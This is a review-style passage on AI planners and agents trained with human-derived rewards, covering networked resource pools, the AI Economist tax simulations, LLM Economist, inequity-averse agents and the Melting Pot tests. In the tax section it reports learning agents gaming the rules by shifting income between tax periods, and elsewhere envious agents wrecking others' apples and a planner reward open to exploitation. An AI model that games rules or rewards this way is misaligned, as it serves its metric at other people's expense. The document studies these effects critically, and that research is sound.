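When the planner was trained from the reward alone, none of eight runs achieved more than 90% cooperation, and the average was 5%. Seven of eight runs succeeded when the planner began by imitating three hand-written rules (equal division, proportional division and a version of the interpolating rule from the four-player pool study). None succeeded when it imitated only the first two. The imitation ended halfway through training, so the final policy could differ from the rules, but success still depended on the interpolating rule, which other researchers had obtained by studying a planner trained for people.

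Oin and colleagues then approximated the learned policy with two simpler rules. Both divide each pool using a weighted mix of three methods: equal shares, shares in proportion to contributions, and giving everything to the agent at the centre of the pool. In the first rule, the weights depend only on the average resources of the pool's members. For the poorest pools, the mix is 55% proportional, 40% equal and 4% to the centre, while for most richer pools it is around 90% proportional or more. The equal shares help defectors keep enough resources to cooperate later.

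In the second rule, the weights also depend on how many neighbours the central agent has. Agents with only two neighbours sometimes keep a large part of their own pool, up to 47% of the mix. Pools around agents with three to six neighbours are almost entirely proportional, and pools around hubs include as much as 32% equal division.

The rules and the planner then ran for 20,000 rounds on newly generated networks of four types:

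- In regular networks, where every agent has the same number of neighbours, both simple rules did well.
- In scale-free networks, which have a few hubs and many agents with few links, the first rule did worse and the second kept cooperation high.
- In random networks, the learned planner raised cooperation at first, but cooperation later declined and inequality grew. The first rule also did worse than on regular networks, while the second did well.
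- Small-world networks, which start from regular local links and redirect about a tenth of them at random, gave the same pattern as random networks.

The second rule transferred better than the neural network it came from, even though Oin and colleagues had fitted it on a single scale-free network. It also stayed stable when they changed the pool limit, the growth rate, the number of agents and $\kappa$.

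Under the rule, the Gini coefficients were about 0.28 on scale-free networks, 0.21 on random ones and 0.05 on small-world ones, almost exactly what equal division would give if everyone always cooperated. When everyone cooperates and the pools are at their limit, agents contribute nearly the same amount to each pool however many neighbours they have, so proportional and equal division give almost the same result. The match, which Oin and colleagues take as a sign of fairness, is therefore better evidence of how well the rule gets agents to cooperate than of how much it redistributes. The remaining inequality comes from the network, because agents with more neighbours draw on more pools.

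### People and copying agents

In live tests by McKee and colleagues, the planner's recommendations led to more cooperation than three alternatives in groups of 16 people recruited from one online platform. The participants were new, but they played the same game used in training. Larger networks, other payoffs and players with experience of the planner remain untested.

The results from the simulations by Oin and colleagues apply to agents that follow the Fermi rule. Varying $\kappa$ changes how reliably these agents copy success, but they still can't plan ahead, remember how somebody treated them or try something that no neighbour is doing. Once every agent cooperates, no defector is left to copy, so cooperation continues as long as no agent becomes too poor. In a human group, however, anyone can defect at any time.

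The experiment with people also gives a reason to doubt that the copying rule describes how people behave. Under the planner that McKee and colleagues trained, defectors earned at least as much on average as cooperators, yet cooperation rose. Agents that nearly always copy higher earners would probably have drifted towards defection. Oin and colleagues list the fixed copying rule and the lack of human data as limitations, and propose experiments with people.

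*Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation* (Kulkarni and Brunswicker, 2024) places a planner in a four-player public goods game without a network, where it tries to raise the other players' contributions through its own. The other three are simulated players whose reactions to earlier contributions resemble those in published human data. Total contributions were 8% to 9% higher than in games with four simulated players. The simulated players' resemblance to people makes it more plausible that the planner would work with people than one trained on players that only imitate success, but it has not been tested with people.

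None of these rewards measures what people prefer. Kulkarni and Brunswicker reward contributions, and Oin and colleagues reward the resources that agents hold, though a few rich agents could hold most of them. Agents that follow the Fermi rule have no preferences about the planner. In the experiment by McKee and colleagues, people could reject a recommendation, and the researchers regard these decisions as revealing preferences. But a player who accepts a link shows only that she prefers it to no link at that moment. Each participant also met just one planner, as in the four-player pool study, so they couldn't compare planners.

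## Setting taxes for agents that learn to avoid them

The simulated players in the network and common pool studies react to a planner's rules but can't work out a way around them, because virtual players repeat patterns from recordings and agents that follow the Fermi rule only copy their neighbours. In *The AI Economist* (2020), Stephan Zheng, Trott and colleagues at Salesforce Research trained a planner to set income taxes for agents that keep learning while the rates change. Like the planner trained on self-interested players in the public goods game, this one learned without recordings of people. The group revised its experiments in later versions of *The AI Economist*, a preprint (2021) and a journal article (2022).

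### Wood, stone and houses

In the main version, four agents move around a grid of 25 by 25 squares for 1,000 steps. They gather wood and stone, trade them for coins in an open market, and can turn one unit of each into a house. A house pays its builder 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 or 22.2 coins, depending on the agent's skill. Every action except idling costs labour. An agent with $C_i$ coins and total labour $L_i$ has utility

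$$u_i = \frac{C_i^{1-\eta} - 1}{1-\eta} - L_i, \qquad \eta = 0.23,$$

and its reward at each step is the change in $u_i$.

An extra coin is worth about 0.35 units of utility to an agent with 100 coins, but only 0.20 to one with 1,000. The labour of building a house subtracts 2.1 units. The most skilled agent, holding 1,000 coins, gains about 2.4 units from another house, before accounting for the wood and stone. If a 50% tax applies to that income and the agent gets a quarter of the revenue back, the gain drops to about 0.7, so taxes can easily stop a skilled agent from building.

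The agents learned to specialise without instruction. Those with low building skill mostly gathered and sold materials, and the most skilled agent bought materials and built houses.

An episode has ten tax periods of 100 steps. At the start of each period, the planner sets a marginal rate for each of seven income brackets, in multiples of five percentage points. A marginal rate applies only to the income within its bracket. The bracket limits are those of the 2018 US federal income tax, with one coin standing for $1,000, so the top bracket begins at about 510 coins per period. All agents face the same rates and share the revenue equally. The planner sees what agents own and earn but not how skilled they are.

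### Equality times productivity

Zheng and colleagues rewarded the planner for increases in

$$\Big(1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,G\Big)\sum_i C_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of agents and $G$ is the Gini coefficient of their coins. The sum is productivity and the bracket is equality. The factor $N/(N-1)$ is there because the Gini coefficient of four agents can't exceed 0.75, and with it, equality runs from 0, when one agent has everything, to 1.

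The researchers chose this product themselves as a stand-in for what society wants, without drawing on a vote, survey or experiment. It is human-derived only in the sense that it measures welfare as economists might define it. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their method works with any other objective. *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that the definition of welfare heavily influences the resulting policy, and gives the lowest-income agent's reward as an alternative.

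The product looks neutral, but it contains a precise judgement about whose coins matter. The Gini coefficient is built from the gaps between pairs of agents, and for four agents the formula reduces to the total number of coins minus a third of the sum of the six gaps. Ranked from poorest to richest, with $C_{(1)}$ the poorest, this equals

$$2\,C_{(1)} + \tfrac{4}{3}\,C_{(2)} + \tfrac{2}{3}\,C_{(3)} + 0\cdot C_{(4)}.$$

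An extra coin for the richest agent adds nothing to the reward, because the larger gaps cancel the larger total. If the agents have 100, 200, 300 and 400 coins, the reward is about 667. If they have 170 each, it is 680, so the planner would favour the second economy, although it is 32% smaller and three of the four agents have less. Some people would agree with that choice and others wouldn't, but the training included no way to measure this.

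The product does not include labour, so two economies in which agents hold the same coins get the same score even if agents in one worked twice as hard. The agents have some protection because labour counts against their own reward, and they stop working when the extra coins no longer make up for it.

In the later versions, Zheng and colleagues also trained planners on a second objective, an average of the agents' utilities that gives more weight to poorer agents. Unlike the first objective, it includes labour. They call this average "utilitarian", though in the 2020 paper that word referred only to an average with equal weights.

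### Training both levels at once

When the planner changes the tax rates, the agents get a different reward for the same work, so the behaviour that was best under the old rates may not be best under the new ones. When the agents change their behaviour, the planner's old estimates of what a tax achieves become wrong. Each side also tries random actions, which the other side can mistake for lasting changes.

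The most damaging outcome is that agents learn to do nothing. Nearly every action requires labour, but only building and selling bring in coins. An agent early in training that wanders around and then loses most of its first income to a random 90% tax has a strong reason to stay idle. The planner can't learn from idle agents either, because changing the tax rate has no effect on agents without income.

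The 2021 preprint describes three measures against this:

1. The agents first train without taxes, and the cost of labour rises gradually, so they find out how to earn money before effort becomes expensive.
2. Taxes then start with a maximum rate of 10%. The limit rises to 100% over 27 million steps.
3. Early in this second phase, the training rewards the planner for setting rates almost at random. Agents thus meet many different tax schedules and learn to respond to the rates they see. Over 50 million steps, the pressure to be random weakens, and the planner begins to optimise.

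The second phase lasts a billion steps. Even with these measures, the planner's reward swung up and down before it settled. The planner also failed to improve if the randomness faded too quickly, because the agents' poor decisions distorted its reward.

The planner found similar taxes in repeated runs with the same map and objective, with a median distance of 0.15 between two schedules. When Zheng and colleagues changed the map, the number of agents or the objective, the median distance was 0.57. They take this as evidence that the method adapts. It also means that taxes learned in one economy may suit another badly.

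### The Saez formula as an opponent

The main competitor was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best marginal rate at income $z$ as

$$\tau(z) = \frac{1 - G(z)}{1 - G(z) + a(z)\,e(z)}.$$

Here $G(z)$ is the average weight that society gives to people who earn more than $z$, not the Gini coefficient. The term $a(z)$ is large when many people earn about $z$ compared with the number who earn more. This matters because a higher rate at $z$ discourages people who earn about $z$ from earning more, while it only collects money from everybody above. The elasticity $e(z)$ measures how strongly people near $z$ react, as the percentage by which their income rises when the share they keep rises by 1%.

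The first test was a one-step economy that satisfies the formula's assumptions. Each of 100 agents chooses only how many hours to work, and nobody's choice affects anyone else's wage. An agent with an hourly wage of 20 would work about 42 hours without tax and about 32 with a 50% tax. The planner's tax rates and the resulting welfare were nearly the same as the formula's, so two-level training can find the right answer in a case where the answer is known.

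The 2020 paper reports that, in the economy with trading, equality times productivity was 16% higher under the planner than under the Saez tax, the next best policy. Compared with no taxes, equality was 47% higher and productivity 11% lower.

The Saez tax could have done better in that comparison. Zheng and colleagues had estimated the elasticity by regression, from recent incomes and tax rates. For the later versions, they tried a range of values and kept the one that gave the highest welfare. With four agents, the best value was about 3, whereas regression gave 0.87. If $1 - G = 0.8$ and $a = 2$, for example, the formula sets a rate of 31% with the lower elasticity and 12% with the higher one. Against the tuned formula, the planner's lead was 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten. Part of the original 16% lead may have come from a badly tuned Saez tax, though the training also differed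 between versions.

On the second objective, the planner's lead was 8% with four agents and 2% with ten. With ten agents, the US federal tax schedule often beat Saez's formula on equality times productivity, and on one map the planner's lead over the federal schedule was not significant.

Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch between 0.87 and 3 to trade. Only the best builder earns enough to pay the rate on income between 204 and 510 coins. When that rate rises, this agent buys less wood and stone, so prices fall and the two least skilled agents earn less. The formula assumes that one person's reaction to a tax doesn't affect other people's incomes. The learned planner doesn't rely on this assumption, and under its taxes the less skilled agents earned 9% more from trading.

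### How the agents lowered their taxes

The agents can't hide income from the planner, so they can't evade tax, but they learned to avoid some of it legally by alternating between high and low incomes from one tax period to the next. Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming. In the terms used for the other games, it is rule exploitation, because the agents gain from each period being taxed separately.

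Suppose the tax rate is 40% on the first 50 coins earned in a period and 10% on anything above that. An agent that earns 50 coins in each of two periods pays 20 each time, or 40 in total. An agent that earns 100 in the first period and nothing in the second pays 20 on the first 50 coins and 5 on the rest, or 25 in total. Both earn 100 coins, but the second agent pays 15 less.

With the rates reversed, to 10% on the first 50 coins and 40% above that, the steady agent pays 10 coins in tax and the alternating agent pays 25. Shifting income reduces tax only where marginal rates fall as income rises, because only then is a coin taxed less when it is added to an already high income.

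| Tax | Marginal rates as income rises | Did agents shift income? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal, 2018 | Rise from 10% to 37% | No |
| Saez formula | Mostly fall | Yes |
| Learned planner | Rise and fall | Yes |

The 2020 paper attributes the gaming to the lower top rates of the Saez and learned schedules. This isn't quite right for the learned schedule, whose highest rate was on income above 510 coins. But it did tax income between 160 and 510 coins at a low rate, lower than some of the rates below 160. In the 2022 article, income between 39 and 160 coins was taxed most heavily, and the rates just above that were again low. An agent that would otherwise earn 150 coins in each of two periods can earn all 300 in one of them, so that most of the second 150 is taxed at the low rate.

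The federal schedule is a useful control. Agents under it had the same opportunity to move income around but didn't, as one would expect if falling rates caused the shifting. But the control isn't perfect, because the federal rates also stayed the same in every period, whereas the other two taxes could change. Some of the shifting might have come from agents waiting for a period with lower rates.

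Several features of the simulation make it easy to shift income between periods. Income is the change in an agent's coins during a period, so an agent can gather wood and stone in one period and not be taxed on them until it sells them or builds with them in the next. Agents can go a period without income because they have no rent or food to pay for. They also share one neural network, so anything one agent learns is available to the rest. Real taxpayers would find it harder to shift wages, though perhaps not business profits.

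An agent that shifts its income to avoid tax gains at the other agents' expense. In the worked example, the 15 coins of missing tax would have been split equally among the four agents, so the agent that shifted its income gains 11.25 coins and the other three lose 3.75 each. If the richest agent does this, the planner's reward falls by the full 15, because the richest agent's coins have zero weight and the weights of the other three add up to 4.

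The planner may have kept a schedule that rewards shifting because it gained more than it lost. A low rate on high incomes encourages the best builder to keep working and to buy materials from the others. The planner may also have missed a better schedule. Zheng and colleagues emphasise that it achieved the highest welfare despite the gaming. That is true of the comparisons they ran, but they did not test a planner restricted to rates that never fall as income rises, or one that taxed average income over several periods. In the example, taxing the two-period average would collect 40 coins from both agents.

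### People in place of the agents

In their 2020 paper, Zheng and colleagues also report experiments with people in the United States, recruited through the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants played in groups of four and received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their utility in the game. The researchers had to change the game considerably to make it playable.

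| | Learning agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | Open market | None |
| What costs labour | Moving, gathering, trading, building | Building only |
| Length of a tax period | 100 steps | 300 steps, or 30 seconds |
| Learned tax | A network that can set new rates each period | One fixed schedule |
| Bracket limits | As in the US tax, scaled to coins | A third of those |

The researchers dropped trading from the version for human players because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough. They also lowered the tax bracket limits, because people produced less than the agents and few would otherwise have reached the upper brackets. The screen showed players how many more houses they could profitably build in the current period, so they did not have to work out part of a decision that the agents had to learn.

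The learned tax, called "Camelback", had high rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins. Zheng and colleagues picked it from planners that had done at least as well as the other taxes in simulation. Each group was supposed to play one episode under each of four taxes, in random order.

In the first batch, the researchers dropped six episodes with very low production, which left 51, about 13 per tax. Equality times productivity was about the same under Camelback as under the Saez tax, and Camelback was significantly better only when compared with no tax. Even that result may be less certain than it looks, because the test treated participants as separate observations although the four players in an episode share a single value of equality times productivity.

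The second batch kept the groups fixed and tested differences between groups, which is sounder. The researchers report the weighted average of utilities for this batch, and Camelback did significantly better on it than all three alternatives. They report each measure for only one batch, so it is unclear whether either result would hold in the other. The significant result was also on a different measure from the one the planner had trained on.

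Zheng and colleagues call the outcome encouraging and say that the policy transferred without recalibrating the tax rates, but very little besides the rates stayed the same. In the simulations, the planner beat the Saez tax partly by keeping trade going between the best builder and the less skilled agents. The game people played had no market, so this advantage couldn't appear, and a tie with Saez is about what one might expect. The experiment also couldn't test a planner that responds to the players, because the tax schedule was fixed. The results show that one learned set of rates didn't fail badly when people played a simpler game.

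People blocked one another's access to wood and stone and trapped other players in corners, which lowered production and made results vary widely. The agents had learned not to do this, perhaps because they could trade. The paper does not report whether people shifted income between periods. They could see the tax schedule and their current rate on the screen, but with 30 seconds per period and only a few episodes, they had little chance to discover this tactic. The 2021 preprint uses only simulation.

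### Later planners and a wider choice of actions

An agent in the four-player economy can take 50 actions: four moves, 44 kinds of buy and sell orders, building, and doing nothing. It can't conceal income, move to another country, form a company or campaign for lower taxes, so the planner can set high rates without facing most of the ways people respond to them. Rawat warns that the successes of reinforcement learning rely on accurate simulators, and a simulator without these responses can make high rates look better than they are. Zheng and colleagues argue that their method escapes the Lucas critique, the objection that relationships in past data break down when a new policy changes people's behaviour. Their agents do adapt to each new policy, but only through the 50 actions available to them.

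Some later work keeps the same economy and changes the learning method. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) trains a planner on the map with four learning agents and compares its method with two other learning algorithms. It again uses the product of equality and productivity as its indicator of welfare. Researchers picked this measure in 2020 as one option among many, and it has since become a benchmark. Sharing a measure makes studies comparable, but it doesn't bring the measure any closer to what people want.

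*Think, Speak, Decide* (2025) gives its simulated taxpayers more to respond to. The government taxes income, wealth and consumption, and households use a language model to interpret written news about the economy.

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) replace both the planner and the workers with a language model. Up to 100 workers each have a written persona with an age, an occupation and often an opinion about taxes, and their skills follow US census data. A worker's only action is to choose how many hours to work each week, from 0 to 100. The planner can move each of seven tax rates by up to 20 percentage points a year. The program adds earlier actions and their results to the prompts, and the model is supposed to improve by reading them, without retraining.

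The two-level problem arose here too. The planner achieved 62% of the best attainable welfare when it changed taxes every 8 steps, before workers had adapted, and 90% when it waited 128 steps. Tax years longer than 128 steps brought no further gain. Karten and colleagues claim in their abstract that the planner improves on the Saez formula, but in their introduction they claim that the two achieve similar welfare.

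Workers with personas may be no closer to people than agents that start from nothing, because some of the prompts tell a worker that its last change in hours lowered its utility and that it should now change them in the other direction. A worker that follows this advice is carrying out a search procedure written by the researchers, so its response to a tax is weak evidence of how a person would respond. In one version, the language model also judges whether a worker is satisfied with its taxes, and dissatisfaction lowers utility. The best tax then depends partly on the opinions in the personas. For example, if an entrepreneur's persona calls high taxes a punishment for success, high taxes on entrepreneurs will lower utility by making that worker dissatisfied.

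The planner's reward in this study is the sum of each worker's utility divided by pre-tax income, $\sum_i u_i / z_i$. Dividing by income is meant to favour the poor, but it also means the planner can sometimes raise its reward by lowering incomes. A worker with an income of 100 and a utility of 50 adds 0.5 to the sum. If higher taxes lead her to earn only 50 and her utility drops to 40, she adds 0.8, so the planner's reward rises even though she is worse off. Karten and colleagues report that pre-tax incomes stayed stable, so the planner doesn't seem to have exploited this. The average that Zheng and colleagues used is less vulnerable because they rescale the weights to add up to 1, so a lower income can't raise the total weight.

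Karten and colleagues also let the workers vote each year on whether to keep the planner or replace it with a challenger, after both had campaigned in writing. They report that these elections raised welfare further. The elections bring voting back into a line of research that had stopped using it, but the same language model plays the planner and the voters' personas, and no people took part.

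## Players given a human-like dislike of inequality

In the experiments so far, the planners had rewards derived from people, while the players imitated people, copied their neighbours or pursued their own earnings. Researchers can also give a player a human-derived reward by training it to maximise a formula that economists have fitted to people's choices in experiments. The most influential of these formulas describes a dislike of inequality.

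### Envy and guilt in one formula

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that some people compare their own earnings with those of each other player. If player $i$ earns $x_i$ in a game with $n$ players, her utility is

$$U_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(x_j - x_i, 0) - \frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(x_i - x_j, 0).$$

The weight $\alpha$ measures how much she dislikes having less than others, and $\beta$ how much she dislikes having more. Researchers often call these dislikes envy and guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assume that $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1 and that $\alpha$ is at least as large as $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, a player who is ahead of one other player is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it over. Inequality among the other players doesn't matter to her.

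The weights can be estimated from simple games. In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share $s$ of some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Accepting has a utility of $s - \alpha(1-2s)$, so the responder should reject any offer below $\alpha/(1+2\alpha)$, which is a third of the money if $\alpha = 1$. To match earlier ultimatum experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people have a $\beta$ of 0, 30% have 0.25 and 40% have 0.6. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles and found averages of 0.47 for $\alpha$ and 0.33 for $\beta$. The estimates varied a lot between studies and between people. Where a study estimated both weights, $\alpha$ was larger only about 40% of the time, contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption.

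Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. A player's utilities are then:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $3$ | $-5\alpha$ |
| Defect | $5 - 5\beta$ | $1$ |

Cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator if $\beta$ exceeds 0.4, but defecting is the best reply to a defector whatever the weights are. Two players with $\beta$ above 0.4 can therefore settle on mutual cooperation or mutual defection, depending on what they expect of each other. With $\beta = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 1$, a player should cooperate only if she thinks the probability that the other will cooperate is at least 6/7, or about 86%. More envy raises this threshold because it makes being the only cooperator worse.

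The threshold of 0.4 is the gain from defecting, 2, divided by the gap it creates between the players' payoffs, 5. In the prisoner's dilemma from the beginning, with $b = 0.2$, the gain is 0.2 and the gap is 1.4, so a $\beta$ above 0.14 is enough. A player with the average $\beta$ of 0.33 would cooperate with a cooperator in that game but not in the one above.

Cooperation is more fragile in larger groups. In the four-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, when three players give equal amounts and the fourth gives nothing, a giver who holds back a coin earns 0.6 more. She also moves one coin ahead of the other two givers, which lowers her utility by $2\beta/3$, and falls one coin less far behind the free rider, which raises it by $\alpha/3$. Under Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions about the weights, she is always better off holding back. The same is true for the other two givers,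 so one selfish player can bring all contributions down to nothing. Fehr and Schmidt point out that people do sustain cooperation when they can punish free riders, even if punishing costs them money.

### Cleaning a river and sparing apples

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced the formula to deep reinforcement learning. In its games, five agents move around a grid, each seeing only part of it, and collect apples worth 1 each. No single action counts as cooperating. In Cleanup, a public goods game, apples grow in a field only if somebody leaves it to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, a commons game, apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby, and an area picked bare never recovers. Agents in both games can fine each other with a beam, which lowers the user's reward by 1 and the target's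 by 50.

The original formula compares final earnings, but these agents earn their apples at different moments. Comparing rewards step by step would put an agent ahead only in the very step in which it eats. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a smoothed record of its rewards,

$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ controls how fast old rewards fade. Agent $i$ then receives

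$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(e_j^t - e_i^t, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(e_i^t - e_j^t, 0),$$

with $N = 5$, and all agents can observe one another's smoothed rewards.

The strongest results came from $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. Both are far from the human averages, but the numbers aren't directly comparable, because the same lead reduces an agent's reward at every step until it fades. If $\gamma\lambda$ were 0.95, a lead of one apple over everyone else would reduce the reward by 0.05 in the first step and slightly less in each later one. If nobody ate anything more, these reductions would add up to a whole apple before discounting. The form of the reward comes from experiments with people, but Hughes and colleagues looked for the weights by trying a range of values in the games.

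As a control, they trained agents only on their own apples, and these failed to reach good outcomes in either game. The two kinds of inequality aversion helped in different games:

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of being ahead ($\beta$) | Large improvement, but most or all agents need it | Small improvement when all five agents have it |
| Dislike of being behind ($\alpha$) | No improvement | Large improvement, even if only one agent has it |

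In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty fastest by clearing waste, because more apples then grow for the others. In groups where all five agents disliked being ahead, two did most of the cleaning. Envy doesn't help in Cleanup, because fining an agent for eating apples doesn't make cleaning more attractive to it.

In Harvest, agents have to refrain from overpicking, and fines can teach them to. With $\alpha = 5$, an agent that is 10 behind one other agent loses 12.5 in reward at every step, so it benefits from giving up 1 to impose a fine that closes the gap. The agent most likely to be fined is the one that has just taken more than the others, so fines discourage overpicking soon after it happens. Guilt is a weaker guide here, because the effect of restraint on other agents depends on where the remaining apples are.

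Hughes and colleagues also delayed the inequality part of the reward, and its benefit disappeared in both games. They conclude that it works largely as an early warning. Overpicking harms the group much later, so a learning agent has trouble connecting the harm to the overpicking, whereas the penalty for inequality arrives almost at once. On this account, the human-derived part of the reward helps the agents mainly by making learning easier.

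Agents in Harvest cooperated, but they lost huge amounts of reward to fines. Under the formula, a narrower gap is an improvement whether the poorer agent gains or the richer one loses. For example, in a small side experiment, two agents were in separate rooms, and the one with half as many apples could press a button that removed the other's uncollected apples. Envious agents pressed the button even though they gained no apples by doing so, while selfish agents left it alone.

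If the reward were meant to represent the group's welfare, this would be reward exploitation. But it roughly describes how people behave. Under the original formula, a player with $\alpha = 0.47$ would give up a dollar if doing so cost a richer player more than about $3.13. People who act on envy might still not want an agent to do so for them, and a reward fitted to their choices can't distinguish acting on envy from wanting an agent to act on it.

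Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable" because cooperation in Cleanup depended on the other agents being guilty too. The formula alone wouldn't make an agent exploitable, since even a player with a high $\beta$ should defect against a defector. But agents that have only trained with others like themselves have little practice dealing with free riders. The evidence is also indirect, because the selfish and guilty agents trained together. It shows that cooperation fails to develop in mixed groups, but it doesn't show what happens when a new selfish agent joins a group that already cooperates.

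### Populations with different preferences

People differ in how much they care about others, whereas most work on such agents had given everyone in a group the same preferences. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, a study that predates McKee's experiments with networks, varied the preferences within a population. They used social value orientation, a psychological measure of how people like to divide rewards between themselves and others, and expressed it as an angle. If agent $i$ receives $r_i$ and the others receive $\bar r_{-i}$ on average, the observed angle and the agent's utility are

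$$\theta_i = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right), \qquad U_i = r_i - w\,\big|\theta_i^{\mathrm{SVO}} - \theta_i\big|.$$

An agent with a target of 0° has no penalty when it gets all the rewards, one with 45° when everyone gets the same, and one with 90° when the others get everything. The angle doesn't depend on the overall size of the rewards, so a 45° agent has no penalty whether everyone gets 1 or everyone gets 100. Only the first term of the utility favours the larger rewards.

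McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents on Cleanup and on HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. Five agents from the population played in each episode. All 30 agents had the same target in uniform populations, while the targets in mixed populations had a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°. Equality in the table runs from 0 to 1, as in the tax simulations.

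| Population | HarvestPatch, total reward | HarvestPatch, equality | Cleanup, total reward | Cleanup, equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

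Populations made up entirely of altruists earned a high total reward, but most of it went to a few agents. Every agent wanted others to have the apples, but some still had to eat them. Most agents specialised in helping and a few in eating, regardless of their partners. Total reward, the usual measure of success in this field, does not show this inequality.

McKee and colleagues therefore also compared the median agent's reward, which was 27.8 in mixed HarvestPatch populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, the figures were 14.4 and 4.2. They attribute the difference to diversity, but their design can't separate the effect of diversity from that of the average target. The best mixed populations had an average target of 75°, and no uniform populations had that target. At 45°, where both kinds were tested, mixed populations earned slightly more in HarvestPatch, and neither kind earned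 much in Cleanup. A wider spread of targets went with a slightly higher median reward only in HarvestPatch when the average target was high. Perhaps it helps most for agents to care a great deal about others' rewards while still caring a little about their own.

The abstract describes the policies from mixed populations as "particularly generalized". However, the agents only played with members of their own population, so the experiment doesn't test how the policies perform with unfamiliar partners. Three years later, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) still described the link between diverse preferences and success with unfamiliar partners as under-explored.

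### Melting Pot: tests with unfamiliar partners

Melting Pot is a test suite for this kind of transfer. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with 21 games and about 85 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios.

Each scenario combines a game with a "background population" of bots. Researchers can train their agents in the game for as long as they like and with any reward, but the agents never meet the bots in training and can't learn during the test. If agents did well in the same game among themselves, a low score therefore suggests that they have trouble playing with new partners.

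The bots were also trained by reinforcement learning. The designers rewarded them for particular events in the game and sometimes linked the resulting behaviours with hand-written rules. One bot in Clean Up cleans only if other players are cleaning. In some scenarios the tested agents are the majority, and in others they are visitors who have to fit in. In one visitor scenario, four agents that prefer red berries join twelve bots that plant green ones. Berries ripen faster when one colour dominates, so the visitors do best by planting green too.

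Another test uses copies of a single agent for all the players. This reveals specialists, such as an agent that has learned to rely on others for part of the work.

In both versions of the suite, the researchers compared selfish agents, trained on their own earnings, with "prosocial" agents, trained on the average earnings of all players. Prosocial agents are not inequality-averse in Fehr and Schmidt's sense. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a prosocial agent that faces a defector gets a reward of 2.5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it should keep cooperating. An agent trained on the Fehr–Schmidt utility should defect. Melting Pot's results are therefore better evidence about unconditional generosity than about a dislike of inequality.

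In the 2021 tests, prosocial agents did worse overall than selfish ones. In Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, two games where players benefit from coordinating, prosocial versions of two algorithms did about as well as the selfish versions in training but performed closer to random play in the tests. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents learned to play significantly better than random.

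Agapiou and colleagues again found that prosocial agents did worse overall and that only they succeeded in Clean Up. This time, prosocial agents also did best in Stag Hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and two versions of Commons Harvest. The reversal in Stag Hunt may be due to the 2022 tests' modified algorithms, additional scenarios, or use of three training runs per game instead of the one used in 2021. The earlier finding that defectors exploit prosocial agents in Stag Hunt is therefore less certain. Both papers conclude that an agent would need to balance self-interest and prosociality according to the situation.

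Prosocial agents score lower partly because they play with unfamiliar partners. A shared reward is also harder to learn from, because an agent gets credit for whatever the others do and may end up doing little itself.

The score counts only what the tested agents earn, which further disadvantages prosocial agents. An agent that gives up 1 so that a bot can gain 3 lowers its own score. Leibo and colleagues measured the bots' earnings separately, in scenarios where the tested agents were not in the majority, and found that bots earned more on average with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. If the bots stand in for people who live with these agents, the bots' earnings matter at least as much as the main score.

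The scale can also mislead. A score of 0 usually represents an agent that moves at random, and 1 represents an agent trained directly on the test scenario. In a game called Coins, random play earns such a large negative reward that every trained agent appears to do well, but when Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play, they saw that none had learned to cooperate.

### The contest and later studies

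A contest based on Melting Pot kept the tested agents' average earnings as its score, rescaled so that a score above 1 beat the best of the 2022 baselines. *Beyond the high score* (2025) relates each entry's results to the cooperative abilities that different scenarios demand. This is sensible because a team could reach a high average through scenarios that require little cooperation.

Some studies use Melting Pot's games without testing transfer to new partners. *CoDreamer* (2024) reports that agents that communicate learn faster and do better on four of the games, but it uses a single shared reward and leaves out the test scenarios, so the agents play only with partners they trained with.

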